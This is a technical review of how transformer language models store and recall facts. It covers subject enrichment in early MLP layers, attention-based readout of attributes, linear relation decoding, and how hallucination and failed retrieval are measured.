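# How language models recall facts, and where recall breaks down

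## What factual recall is and how it is studied

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Training on a vast body of text sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that define it and stay fixed once training ends. The weights end up storing much of the information in that text. For example, when given the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a model continues with "German", although nothing in the prompt states her language. Producing a fact from the weights in this way, with no document or search tool to read it from, is called factual recall. It is one of the main test cases in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a network, because a fact is small and anyone can check it. Recall also fails often enough to matter, and a model produces false answers as fluently as true ones.

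Researchers usually represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, as Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) do in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In the Merkel prompt (from Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026, *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*), the subject is Angela Merkel, the relation is "mother tongue", and the object, or attribute, is German. The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the attribute. Triples are a simplification, since some facts involve several relations at once. For that reason, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) treats each fact it takes from running Wikipedia text as a whole proposition. Most work on the mechanism of recall still uses triples because they let an experimenter change one part and keep the others fixed.

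A chatbot that searches the web can also answer the Merkel question by copying from a page, and the answer looks the same as one recalled from its weights. A correct answer from a system with search therefore reveals little about what its weights hold, so studies of recall leave the search tool out. Retrieval and recall also have different strengths. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion weights, did better on questions about obscure subjects with a retrieved Wikipedia paragraph in its prompt than the much larger GPT-3 did from its weights alone. On popular subjects, retrieval sometimes hurt the large models because the paragraph was misleading.

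### Hallucination, confabulation and failed retrieval

Hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported, whatever its cause. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The model's weights most likely don't store the date. A hallucination like this, in which the model gives a specific answer without stored knowledge to support it, is called a confabulation. A model that repeats a common misconception from its training text is hallucinating but not confabulating, because it has stored the false claim.

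This definition depends on what the weights hold. Researchers cannot simply look that up, so they test the model's behaviour instead, and their tests conflict. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define a confabulation as a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the word only for confident errors that persist across every rephrasing and every sampling setting they try. If any variant produces the correct answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion" instead.

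The two tests give opposite results for one of Farquhar and colleagues' own examples. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Farquhar and colleagues' test classifies this as a confabulation, while Kim and colleagues' test classifies the knowledge as accessible because some of the answers were correct. Both tests have weaknesses. A model that picks blindly between two candidates will be right about half the time, and a model may also repeat the same unsupported guess on every attempt. Kim and colleagues treat their labels as diagnostics that depend on how many variants of a question are tried, though the labels stabilize after about ten paraphrases.

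The dispute over terms reflects an ambiguity in every wrong answer. The fact may be missing from the model's weights, or the model may have failed to retrieve it. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) deliberately caused retrieval failures. They picked questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts, then changed only the surrounding text. Mistral-7B, for example, had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean. When given a new sample question and an instruction to be factual and precise, it answered "Pacific Ocean". Across three small models and two sets of questions, even this mild change made 4 to 12 percent of the answers wrong.

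In current models, failed retrieval may be a larger problem than missing knowledge. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if a model can complete the Wikipedia passage it came from, or answer a question placed at the end of that passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the 2,150 facts tested, yet failed to recall 25 to 33 percent of them without first writing out intermediate reasoning. The bar for recall is high, since a model must correctly answer four differently worded questions, two of which give the attribute and ask for the subject. A long passage may also help a model guess, although the researchers screened out completions that looked guessable. Still, the gap is wide. A missing fact calls for more training or a search tool, while a fact that is encoded but not recalled may need only a different prompt.

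### From prompt to answer inside a transformer

Nearly all of this research concerns the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words get one token each, but rarer names are split into several. For example, the GPT models examined in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) split "Pietro Mennea" into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers; the largest version of GPT-2 has 48.

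Each token position keeps its own running vector from the bottom of the stack to the top. This is the residual stream. A layer adds to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

Here h(l) is the vector that enters layer l at some position, and h(l+1) is the vector that leaves it. The other two terms are the outputs of the layer's two parts. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares the directions in this vector space to sliders. Each slider stands for a property, and successive layers push it up or down.

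The attention term is the sum of the outputs of many attention heads. For a given position, each head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes the weighted average of their vectors and multiplies it by a matrix. Only attention moves information between positions, and only from earlier positions to later ones. In the Merkel prompt, the vector at "Angela" can therefore contain nothing about "Merkel". The vector at "Merkel" can include information from the whole name and from "mother tongue", which comes before it. The vector at "is", from which the model must produce its answer, can receive information about whose language is at issue only through attention.

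The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron and also known as the feed-forward layer, works on one position at a time. In most models it computes

MLP(l) = W_out · σ(W_in · (h(l) + attention(l)))

where W_in maps the vector into a wider space, the nonlinear function σ damps some of the resulting numbers, and W_out maps back to the original width. (GPT-J, another model common in this literature, runs attention and MLP side by side, so its MLP does not see the attention output of the same layer.) Beckmann gives an idealised picture of how such a step could hold a fact. A head copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan"; W_in responds to the two names together; W_out then adds directions for "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls". Real networks spread such associations over many numbers at once, but the picture shows how a fixed matrix can store a fact and release it when the right name arrives.

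After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and "German" gets the highest. When an attribute takes several tokens, researchers often check only the first, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

### Reading activations and changing them

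An activation is any vector or number that the model computes while it processes a text. Researchers can read activations to establish that information is present, but they must change activations to establish that the output depends on it.

The simplest tool for reading hidden states is the logit lens, which multiplies the hidden state at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix and treats the product as if it were the final logits (*LLM Microscope*, 2025). If "German" is already the top-ranked token at the position of "is" halfway through the layers, the hidden state there points towards the answer. The lens misses any contribution a hidden state makes through later layers, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out, so the absence of "German" from the top-ranked tokens does not prove that the fact is absent.

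A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict something from a model's activations, such as the subject's nationality or whether the coming answer will be correct. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain a signal that correlates with the label. This doesn't show whether the model uses that signal, or whether the signal represents the property the label describes. For instance, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) finds that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its output is true.

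Researchers using a probe have to decide in advance what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder can reveal concepts that nobody thought to test for. It is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a very large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Many of these directions, called features, have a meaning that people can interpret. The reconstructions lose some information, however. Sharkey and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

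Activation patching is the standard way to intervene on a model's activations. Researchers run the model on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", save an activation, and insert it at the same place during the Merkel run. If the answer changes from "German" to "English", that activation carries information that determines which of the two the model gives. Patching can't detect information the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a language. Causal tracing, the variant Meng and colleagues used, corrupts the subject with noise and then restores single activations.

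Geva and colleagues intervened on attention instead. They set the attention score from one position to another to minus infinity over a band of layers, which makes the corresponding weight zero, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. A large fall shows that needed information travels along that link in those layers, but not what the information is or where it came from. A small fall does not prove that the link is unused, because networks have other ways to produce the same answer. For most of the facts they tested in two 8-billion-parameter models, Hochman and colleagues found at least one alternative set of layers that was enough to produce the attribute.

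An attribution graph is a hypothesis about how a model gets from a single prompt to its answer. The nodes are the features active on that prompt, and the edges estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. The graph may be wrong because the features leave part of the activations unexplained and the edges are usually calculated with quick approximations.

A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use. For example, a probe might read Merkel's degree in physics from the vector at her surname while the model completes the mother-tongue prompt. Deleting that information would probably not change the model's answer, "German". To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to remove or swap it and see the output change. Sharkey and colleagues therefore advise treating a probe's result as a hypothesis about what matters causally, and testing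 it with an intervention.

### Scoring detectors, and two datasets

Researchers use some of these signals to flag answers that are likely to be wrong, and usually score such a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector gives a random wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a random right one. Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of them, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

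A detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise many false alarms when few answers are wrong. A detector that catches 80 percent of wrong answers and flags 20 percent of correct ones has an AUROC of about 0.8. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it will flag 40 of them, along with 190 correct answers.

CounterFact is one of two datasets that recur throughout this literature. Meng and colleagues built it to test edits to a model's facts. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true fact with a false substitute, such as the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The records also include rephrased prompts and prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which an edit should not change the model's answers. Other researchers have used CounterFact as a source of simple prompts. Geva and colleagues took about 1,200 for each of their two models, keeping only those that the model already completed correctly.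 This filter makes sense for tracing how recall works, but it means that the results describe only successful recall.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a dataset of about 14,000 questions that cover 16 relations. Each question comes from a template filled in with a triple from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The dataset also records the monthly Wikipedia page views of each question's subject as a measure of popularity. GPT-3 correctly answered 35 percent of all the questions but only 19 percent of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Those scores are for 2022 models, but the dataset is still useful because it lets researchers compare famous subjects with obscure ones. Accuracy on some relations, such as "country", stayed high even for obscure subjects, apparently because models can guess from surface clues such as the form of a name. Similarly, a model that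 had never stored Merkel's mother tongue might well answer the Merkel prompt correctly by guessing German from her name alone.

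## How early layers build up what is known about a name

Before a model can recall Angela Merkel's mother tongue, it has to identify whom the prompt is about. No single token is enough, because many people are called "Angela", and the table that turns tokens into vectors has the same entry for "Jordan" whether the word is a surname or a country. The model therefore combines the tokens of a name in its first layers, then adds stored information about the person or thing with that name. This second stage, called subject enrichment, takes place at the last token of the name.

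Geva and colleagues (2023) describe enrichment as the first of three steps in recall. Early layers add many attributes to the vector at "Merkel", such as her nationality, office and language. Information about the relation, "mother tongue", then reaches the vector at "is". In later layers, attention heads use the vector at "is" as a query to extract the matching attribute from the vector at "Merkel".

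### Gathering the name at its last token

Only the last token of a name has a vector that can include information from all the others. Geva and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 depends on that token by blocking the answer position from attending to all but one of the name's tokens. GPT-2 usually still made the same prediction if it could attend to the last token, but the probability of the answer typically fell by 50 to 100 percent when they blocked that token.

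In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a language model combines the tokens of a name. They gave Pythia 2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. The model gave each athlete's correct sport a probability above 50 percent. In layers 0 and 1, attention heads copy the earlier tokens of the name to the last one. The result is roughly a sum of token vectors, but each token goes into its own part of the vector space, so "Duncan" as a first name is represented differently from "Duncan" as a surname. A linear classifier can't read the sport well from this sum until the MLP layers that follow, mainly layers 2 to 6, transform it.

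The lookup barely depends on the rest of the prompt. When the Google DeepMind team gave the model only a start marker and the athlete's name, the classifier lost little accuracy, so Pythia apparently retrieves Michael Jordan's sport whether or not the prompt mentions sports. In the Merkel prompt, the words "mother tongue" come before the name and could influence the enrichment, but the athlete results suggest that such influence is weak. The team also found a looser version of this pattern in ordinary text. Cutting a passage to its last five tokens changed the early layers' vectors much less than the later layers', though even the earliest layers used some distant context, especially at punctuation marks.

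The vector at the last token doesn't have to contain the spelling of the name. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained a prompt vector that makes a model write out a name given only the vector at its last token. Models with up to about 7 billion weights reproduced at most 65 percent of names exactly. One of them, Phi-2, reached 93 percent when it could also copy from the original text. The researchers conclude that the last token's vector doesn't generally hold the entire name. This is compatible with enrichment, since a vector can represent that someone is a basketball player without containing every letter of their name, and many of the failed attempts were close in meaning to the right name.

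Models still process names differently from random token sequences. Phi-2 scored only 9 percent on random three-token sequences. How often a name appeared in a large body of training text mattered more than how many tokens it had, which suggests that enrichment adds less information when the subject is obscure.

### An MLP layer as a memory

The formula for an MLP layer given earlier can also be written as a sum over its neurons:

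MLP(x) = Σ f(k_i · x) v_i

Here x is the vector entering the layer, k_i is neuron i's row of W_in, v_i is its column of W_out, and f is the nonlinear function. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) calls k_i a key and v_i a value. The more closely x matches a neuron's key, the more of its value the neuron adds to the residual stream.

A toy calculation puts numbers to Beckmann's example of Michael Jordan. Suppose the vector at "Jordan" has just four coordinates, standing for "Michael", "Jordan", "basketball" and "Chicago". After attention has copied the first name across, the vector is (1, 1, 0, 0). Let f(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and let each neuron subtract a threshold before applying f. (The short formula leaves thresholds out.)

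- Neuron A has key (1, 1, 0, 0), threshold 1 and value (0, 0, 2, 1).
- Neuron B has key (2, 2, 0, 0), threshold 2.5 and value (0, 0, 2, 0).

| Name | Activation of A | Activation of B | Added to "basketball" | Added to "Chicago" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 2 + 2 − 2.5 = 1.5 | 1 × 2 + 1.5 × 2 = 5 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Michael Smith | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keith Jordan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

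Neither name alone exceeds either threshold, so each neuron acts as an AND gate. For Michael Jordan, the layer adds (0, 0, 5, 1) and the residual stream becomes (1, 1, 5, 1). The stream now encodes his sport and city as well as his name, even though no one has asked about his sport or city. Beckmann points out that the same operation retrieves any association stored in the weights during training, including false ones.

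Geva, Schuster and colleagues looked for keys and values of this kind in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 neurons and collected the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students then searched these for recurring patterns and found at least one for every neuron. In the lower layers, the pattern was often a shared last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, it was more often a topic, such as television shows.

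The evidence about values was weaker. The researchers applied the logit lens to each value and checked whether the top-ranked token matched the next token in the text that most activated the neuron. In layers 1 to 10, it almost never did. From layer 11, the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance but still low. Lower layers may represent information in different directions from the output, in which case the test would miss what they store.

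Real layers also use far more than two neurons at a time. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it. These experiments support the idea that an MLP is a collection of pattern detectors whose outputs add up, but they didn't test whether the layers hold facts about named people.

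### Measuring enrichment

Geva and colleagues tested that in 2023, using the 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. They devised the attributes rate to measure how much a vector reveals about a subject. For each subject, they retrieved up to 100 Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it and removed common words and very short tokens, which left about 1,100 candidate tokens. They then applied the logit lens to the vector at the subject's last token and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. The attributes rate is the share of those 50 that appear among the candidates.

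At the subject's last token, the share of top tokens related to the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent, well above the share at the subject's first token or at the answer position. At layer 22 of GPT-J, the top tokens for Joe Montana included "NFL", "quarterback" and "throws". The original token vectors supplied only part of this, since even the best-scoring token in each name averaged 19 percent in GPT-2 and 29 percent in GPT-J.

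To find out where the rest came from, the researchers set the output of either the MLP or the attention part to zero at the subject's last token, for ten layers in a row. Removing the early MLP outputs cut the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88 percent on average, while removing the attention outputs cut it by less than 30 percent. Some of the neurons that contributed most in early layers also promoted words related to the subject. For the composer Leonard Bernstein, one neuron in layer 4 promoted "violin", "rehearsal" and "opera". The researchers picked these examples by hand and did not measure how common they are.

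The attributes rate measures association, which is looser than knowledge. A token counts as an attribute if it occurs anywhere in the retrieved paragraphs, whatever its connection to the subject. GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The logit lens is also less reliable in early layers, so the rate could appear to rise partly because the vectors become easier to read. Geva and colleagues think this can't explain the whole trend, because the rate kept rising in the last layers, where the lens works better.

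Another experiment showed that the model uses the enriched vector. The researchers gave later attention layers only an early-layer version of the subject's vectors, and attention then extracted the answer up to 50 percent less often. Doing the same to the other tokens' vectors had a weaker effect, so those vectors seem to be ready much sooner.

Researchers found the order of the remaining two steps by blocking attention to different parts of the prompt, over nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the path from the relation to the answer position lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 percent at its peak. Blocking the path from the subject lowered it by up to 60 percent, with the peak in later layers. Part of this drop is unrelated to factual recall, because GPT models do worse when they can't attend to the first token of a prompt, whatever it is. With the first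 token left open, the peak drop for the subject shrank to 40 percent, but information from the relation still reached the answer position before information from the subject.

For the final step, the researchers checked whether the output of any attention layer at the answer position already ranked the model's eventual answer first. This happened for 68 percent of the prompts in GPT-2 and 77 percent in GPT-J, compared with 31 and 41 percent for MLP layers. In the subject's own vector, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so attention was doing more than passing along the most prominent item. The three-step account therefore describes most of the correct answers in these two models, but the test didn't capture how the models reached a sizeable minority of them.

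Newer models show a similar pattern, but in some of them early attention layers also matter. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the main interventions on 17 models with up to 14 billion weights, testing each on 100 CounterFact prompts it had completed correctly. In most GPT and Llama models, early MLP layers at the subject's last token mattered most. In Qwen 2.5 models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had a large effect, and blocking them sharply reduced the attributes rate.

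Choe and colleagues infer that Qwen stores many facts in early attention layers. But early attention also gathers the parts of a name. If Qwen works like Pythia, blocking that attention would leave the MLP layers with only part of a name to look up, and the attributes would disappear even if the MLPs stored them all. One of the researchers' tests fits this reading. They restored the subject's clean vectors in a run with a corrupted subject, then corrupted the output of one influential layer again. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, corrupting an MLP layer removed 84 percent of the benefit of the restoration, while corrupting an attention layer removed 8 percent. The researchers attribute the smaller loss to attention's ability to route information around a blocked layer. Their experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

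### Looking for the lookup in single neurons

To find out how MLP layers supply the attributes, neuron by neuron, the Google DeepMind team first reduced Pythia to the parts that the athlete task needs. They replaced everything after layer 15 at the athlete's last name token with a linear classifier built from the weights of a single attention head, and accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 percent. They then removed the text before the name and all attention from layer 2 onwards. With MLP layers up to layer 6, the remaining circuit still got 85 percent of the sports right. It took in a name and produced a sport, using five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons in total.

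The team's simplest hypothesis was that many neurons work like A and B in the toy example, each mapping the tokens of a name directly to all the facts stored about that person. If so, the five layers should work in parallel, and cutting the connections between them should do little harm. But cutting them did substantial harm, particularly the connections leading out of layer 2.

The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. The team took nine facts about Michael Jordan that Pythia could recall and disabled neurons one at a time. A neuron's effect on one fact barely predicted its effect on another. The only pair of facts with a moderate correlation was the year the NBA drafted him and the year of an Olympic appearance, perhaps because both answers are years.

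A further test measured how much of the AND each neuron computes itself. Each neuron's score is its activation on "Michael Jordan", minus its activations on "Keith Jordan" and "Michael Smith", plus its activation on a name that shares neither token. Neuron A scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while a neuron that only adds up evidence from the two tokens scores 0. Many of the real neurons that fed the sport classifier had high scores, but the typical neuron's own nonlinear function accounted for only about 23 percent of its score. The rest was already in its input, so earlier layers must have combined the names first.

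There is a good reason for a network to do this. Suppose a single neuron should activate for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who also played basketball. Since the input is a sum of name vectors,

k · (Michael + Jordan) + k · (Tim + Duncan) = k · (Michael + Duncan) + k · (Tim + Jordan)

If both players on the left exceed the neuron's threshold, at least one of the mixed-up names on the right must exceed it too. The network can avoid this by first scrambling each full name into a distinctive vector, much as a hash function does, and then looking up that vector.

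The evidence for this "hash and lookup" idea was mixed. The MLP layers removed 60 to 70 percent of the additive structure of the names. But pure scrambling would affect known and unknown names alike and would not make the sport easier to detect. In Pythia, known names already produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones in layer 1, and a probe for the sport improved fairly steadily from layer to layer. Scrambling and lookup seem to overlap, and the team found no good way to test a version of the hypothesis that allows for the overlap.

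One neuron in layer 5 was partly interpretable. It activated more for baseball players than for other athletes, separating them with an AUROC of 0.89. Fixing it at its average value raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, from 0.167 to 0.284 on baseball players. But it also activated on the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links" headings, so even this neuron doesn't respond only to baseball.

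### Why a memorised lookup may have no readable steps

After six or seven person-months, the team largely gave up on explaining the lookup at this level. They argued that there may be little to find. A step-by-step explanation of a network requires meaningful intermediate quantities, which arise when many cases share a rule. A network that classifies images can detect edges on the way to recognising objects because edges are useful for many images. By contrast, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers barely helps to work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. Each fact has to be stored separately, so the layers in between need to represent only the name and a partial version of the answer.

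We can still describe a neuron in such a network exactly by listing its value for each athlete, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, but this only restates the lookup table. The team also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of numbers. These networks were no easier to interpret, even though the team had full control over the data.

The argument is convincing for arbitrary facts, but many facts are partly predictable. A surname alone predicts an athlete's sport better than chance, and a person's name is a strong clue to their mother tongue. A model could use meaningful intermediate steps for the predictable part and a lookup table for the exceptions. The athlete study also covered only one relation in one fairly small model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, have since found small groups of neurons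 that map a city to its state. The failure in Pythia is therefore better evidence about isolated facts than about stored knowledge in general.

The team advised treating the early layers as an extension of the token table. Researchers routinely use a token's vector without asking why training gave it those particular numbers. Similarly, they can study which attributes the vector at the end of "Michael Jordan" contains, and how later layers use them, without decoding the 50,000 neurons that produced it. In a later review of the project, Nanda called its results "fairly negative" and favoured other methods, such as transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that imitate MLP layers using more readable parts. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a transcoder and traces the computation through it.

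## How the requested attribute is read out

The enriched vector at "Merkel" holds many attributes, but only one answers the prompt. In the three-step account, attention heads pick out the attribute that matches the relation. Later studies found a less selective process, in which many components each raise the logits of several candidate answers. The correct answer gets the highest logit largely because more components raise it.

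### Adding up partial answers

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied this process mainly in Pythia 2.8B, using a small set of handwritten prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each prompt, they made one list of the subject's attributes, such as Italy and Rome, and another of possible answers to the relation, such as Italy and Spain. Only the correct answer is on both lists.

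Chughtai and colleagues then used direct logit attribution to measure how much each component adds to each candidate's logit. The components' outputs add up in the residual stream, so researchers can multiply each one by the unembedding matrix separately and, apart from a rescaling step, read off its contribution. The team also split each head's contribution into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens.

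They classified the heads by the ratio between the two parts. In a subject head, the subject's tokens contribute more than ten times as much to the correct answer as the relation's tokens do. In a relation head, the ratio is reversed. They called the remaining heads mixed.

Subject heads copy attributes out of the enriched vector, and each one specialises in a category such as sports or facts about countries. They do this even when the prompt is about something else, which the researchers call misfiring. For example, given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the logit of "basketball".

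Relation heads attend to words such as "country of" and raise the logits of many countries, in proportions that hardly depend on the subject. Patching the strongest relation heads did not reduce performance on average, which suggests that they carry little information about the subject. Preliminary results suggest that this is less true in larger models. The MLP layers at the final position also raise the logits of many countries without favouring Italy.

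Mixed heads extract both the correct answer from the subject's tokens and a range of possible answers from the relation's tokens. What they extract from the relation's tokens often favours the correct answer too, apparently because information about the Colosseum has already spread to the words after it. In the Merkel prompt, this can't happen at "mother tongue", because those words come before her name.

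The table below uses invented numbers to show how such contributions could add up for the Colosseum prompt. Each number is the amount added to a token's logit, relative to the average token.

| Component | Italy | Rome | Spain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Mixed heads | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MLP layers | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
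| Total | 6.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

On their own, the subject heads would produce "Rome" and the relation heads would produce "Spain". The mixed heads would rank "Italy" first, but with a probability of only 51 percent among these four tokens. Combining all the contributions raises that probability to 80 percent.

Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern additive. Several components independently support the correct answer, each alongside a different set of other answers, and their sum favours the correct answer even when individual components do not. For example, a network could test whether a number is divisible by 6 by adding 1 to a score if the number is even, adding 1 if it is divisible by 3, and always subtracting 1.5. Only multiples of 6 would have a positive score.

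The researchers speculate that several short computations are easier for a network to learn than one long one. Raising the logits of a few wrong answers also does little harm, because the softmax turns the correct answer's modest lead in logits into a large lead in probability. This would explain why the model ranks other countries and other facts about the Colosseum highly.

Direct logit attribution measures only what a component writes directly to the output, so it misses effects that pass through later layers. The relation can also change where a subject head attends, as in the three-step account. The two accounts are therefore compatible, but the additive account shows that selecting the attribute doesn't depend on a single precise query.

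### Relations as linear functions

If the subject's vector already contains the attribute, a simple function might be enough to read it out. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether each relation corresponds to one matrix W and one vector b:

attribute ≈ W · subject + b

Here "subject" is the vector at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and "attribute" is the final-layer vector from which the model produces its answer.

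The researchers took W and b from the model itself instead of training them. Let F be the model's own computation from the subject's vector s to the final vector. F is not linear, but near any particular subject s₀ it has a linear approximation:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J · (s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives J · s plus a constant, F(s₀) − J · s₀. Hernandez and colleagues computed the matrix and the constant for eight subjects of the same relation, such as eight musicians and their instruments. They averaged the eight matrices to get W and the eight constants to get b. The outputs predicted with W varied too little between subjects, so they also multiplied W by a number greater than 1.

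They applied this method to 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts, mostly in GPT-J. For 48 percent of the relations, the formula reproduced the model's answer for most subjects. It did much worse when they applied it to the subject's original token vector, which supports the idea that early layers have to add the attributes first.

The formula failed most clearly for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method the researchers tried matched its answers more than 6 percent of the time. They suggest there are too many possible names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

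To test whether the model uses what the formula captures, the researchers also ran it in reverse to calculate what change to the vector for Miles Davis should turn "trumpet" into "guitar". They then made that change and checked whether GPT-J's answer changed. For the relations they plotted, such edits worked about as well as inserting the complete vector of a guitarist, so the direction the formula identifies does affect the model's answer.

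More recent work suggests that whether the linear formula works depends largely on the subject's vector. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in OLMo 3 7B, where the formula matched the model's answer for 87.5 percent of capital cities but only 7.5 percent of people's fathers. They built a readout from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", without using the relation to be tested. The higher this readout ranked the model's answers for a relation, the better the linear formula worked for that relation. The rank correlation across 28 relations was 0.74, and it ranged from 0.43 to 0.74 across seven models.

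A country's vector seems to make its capital prominent regardless of the prompt, while a person's vector rarely makes their father prominent. This evidence is only correlational, and there are exceptions. For example, the formula predicts gender from first names well, although nobody is "known for" their gender, because there are only two possible answers. Some scores are also inflated because Rohweder and colleagues, like Hernandez and colleagues, count only the first token of an answer. OLMo's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people whose university they asked about.

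Rohweder and colleagues also tested what each part of the formula contributes by combining the b for "capital" with the W for "largest city" and applying the result to 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The mixed formula named 12 capitals correctly, as many as the original formula for "capital", while b alone named none. For these relations, b determines the kind of answer, and W mainly supplies information about the subject.

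This division resembles the additive account, in which relation heads and MLP layers support a type of answer and subject heads supply facts about the subject. However, the swap involved closely related pairs, and the researchers didn't test whether the W for "currency" could replace the W for "capital".

### A second route through the late MLP layers

For some relations, attention appears to move the subject itself to the answer position, where an MLP layer then converts it into the attribute. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, applied the logit lens at the answer position of GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model. For one prompt about the capital of Poland, the top-ranked token was "Poland" up to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19. The MLP output at layer 19 caused the switch.

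To find out whether this output was specific to Poland, the researchers saved it and inserted it while the model processed unrelated text. The new prompt repeated the meaningless sequence "table mug free China", which made "China" the likely next word and did not mention capitals. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the last six MLP layers with the saved vector, the top-ranked token became "Beijing", so the vector that turned Poland into Warsaw also worked for China.

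The method was less reliable across all countries. The correct capital ranked first in 21 percent of cases, and its typical rank improved from about tenth to third. In about 37 percent of cases, the vector had no real effect. Results for capitals were also weaker in GPT-J. In the linear formula, this mechanism uses only b and leaves the subject's vector unchanged. Hernandez and colleagues tried that simplification on their own relations, and it matched GPT-J's answers less often than the full formula did.

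Merullo and colleagues found this mechanism only for one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, where a fixed vector can shift each subject to its own answer. It probably doesn't explain how a model completes the Merkel prompt, because millions of people share her mother tongue and a fixed vector can't easily shift them all to the same language.

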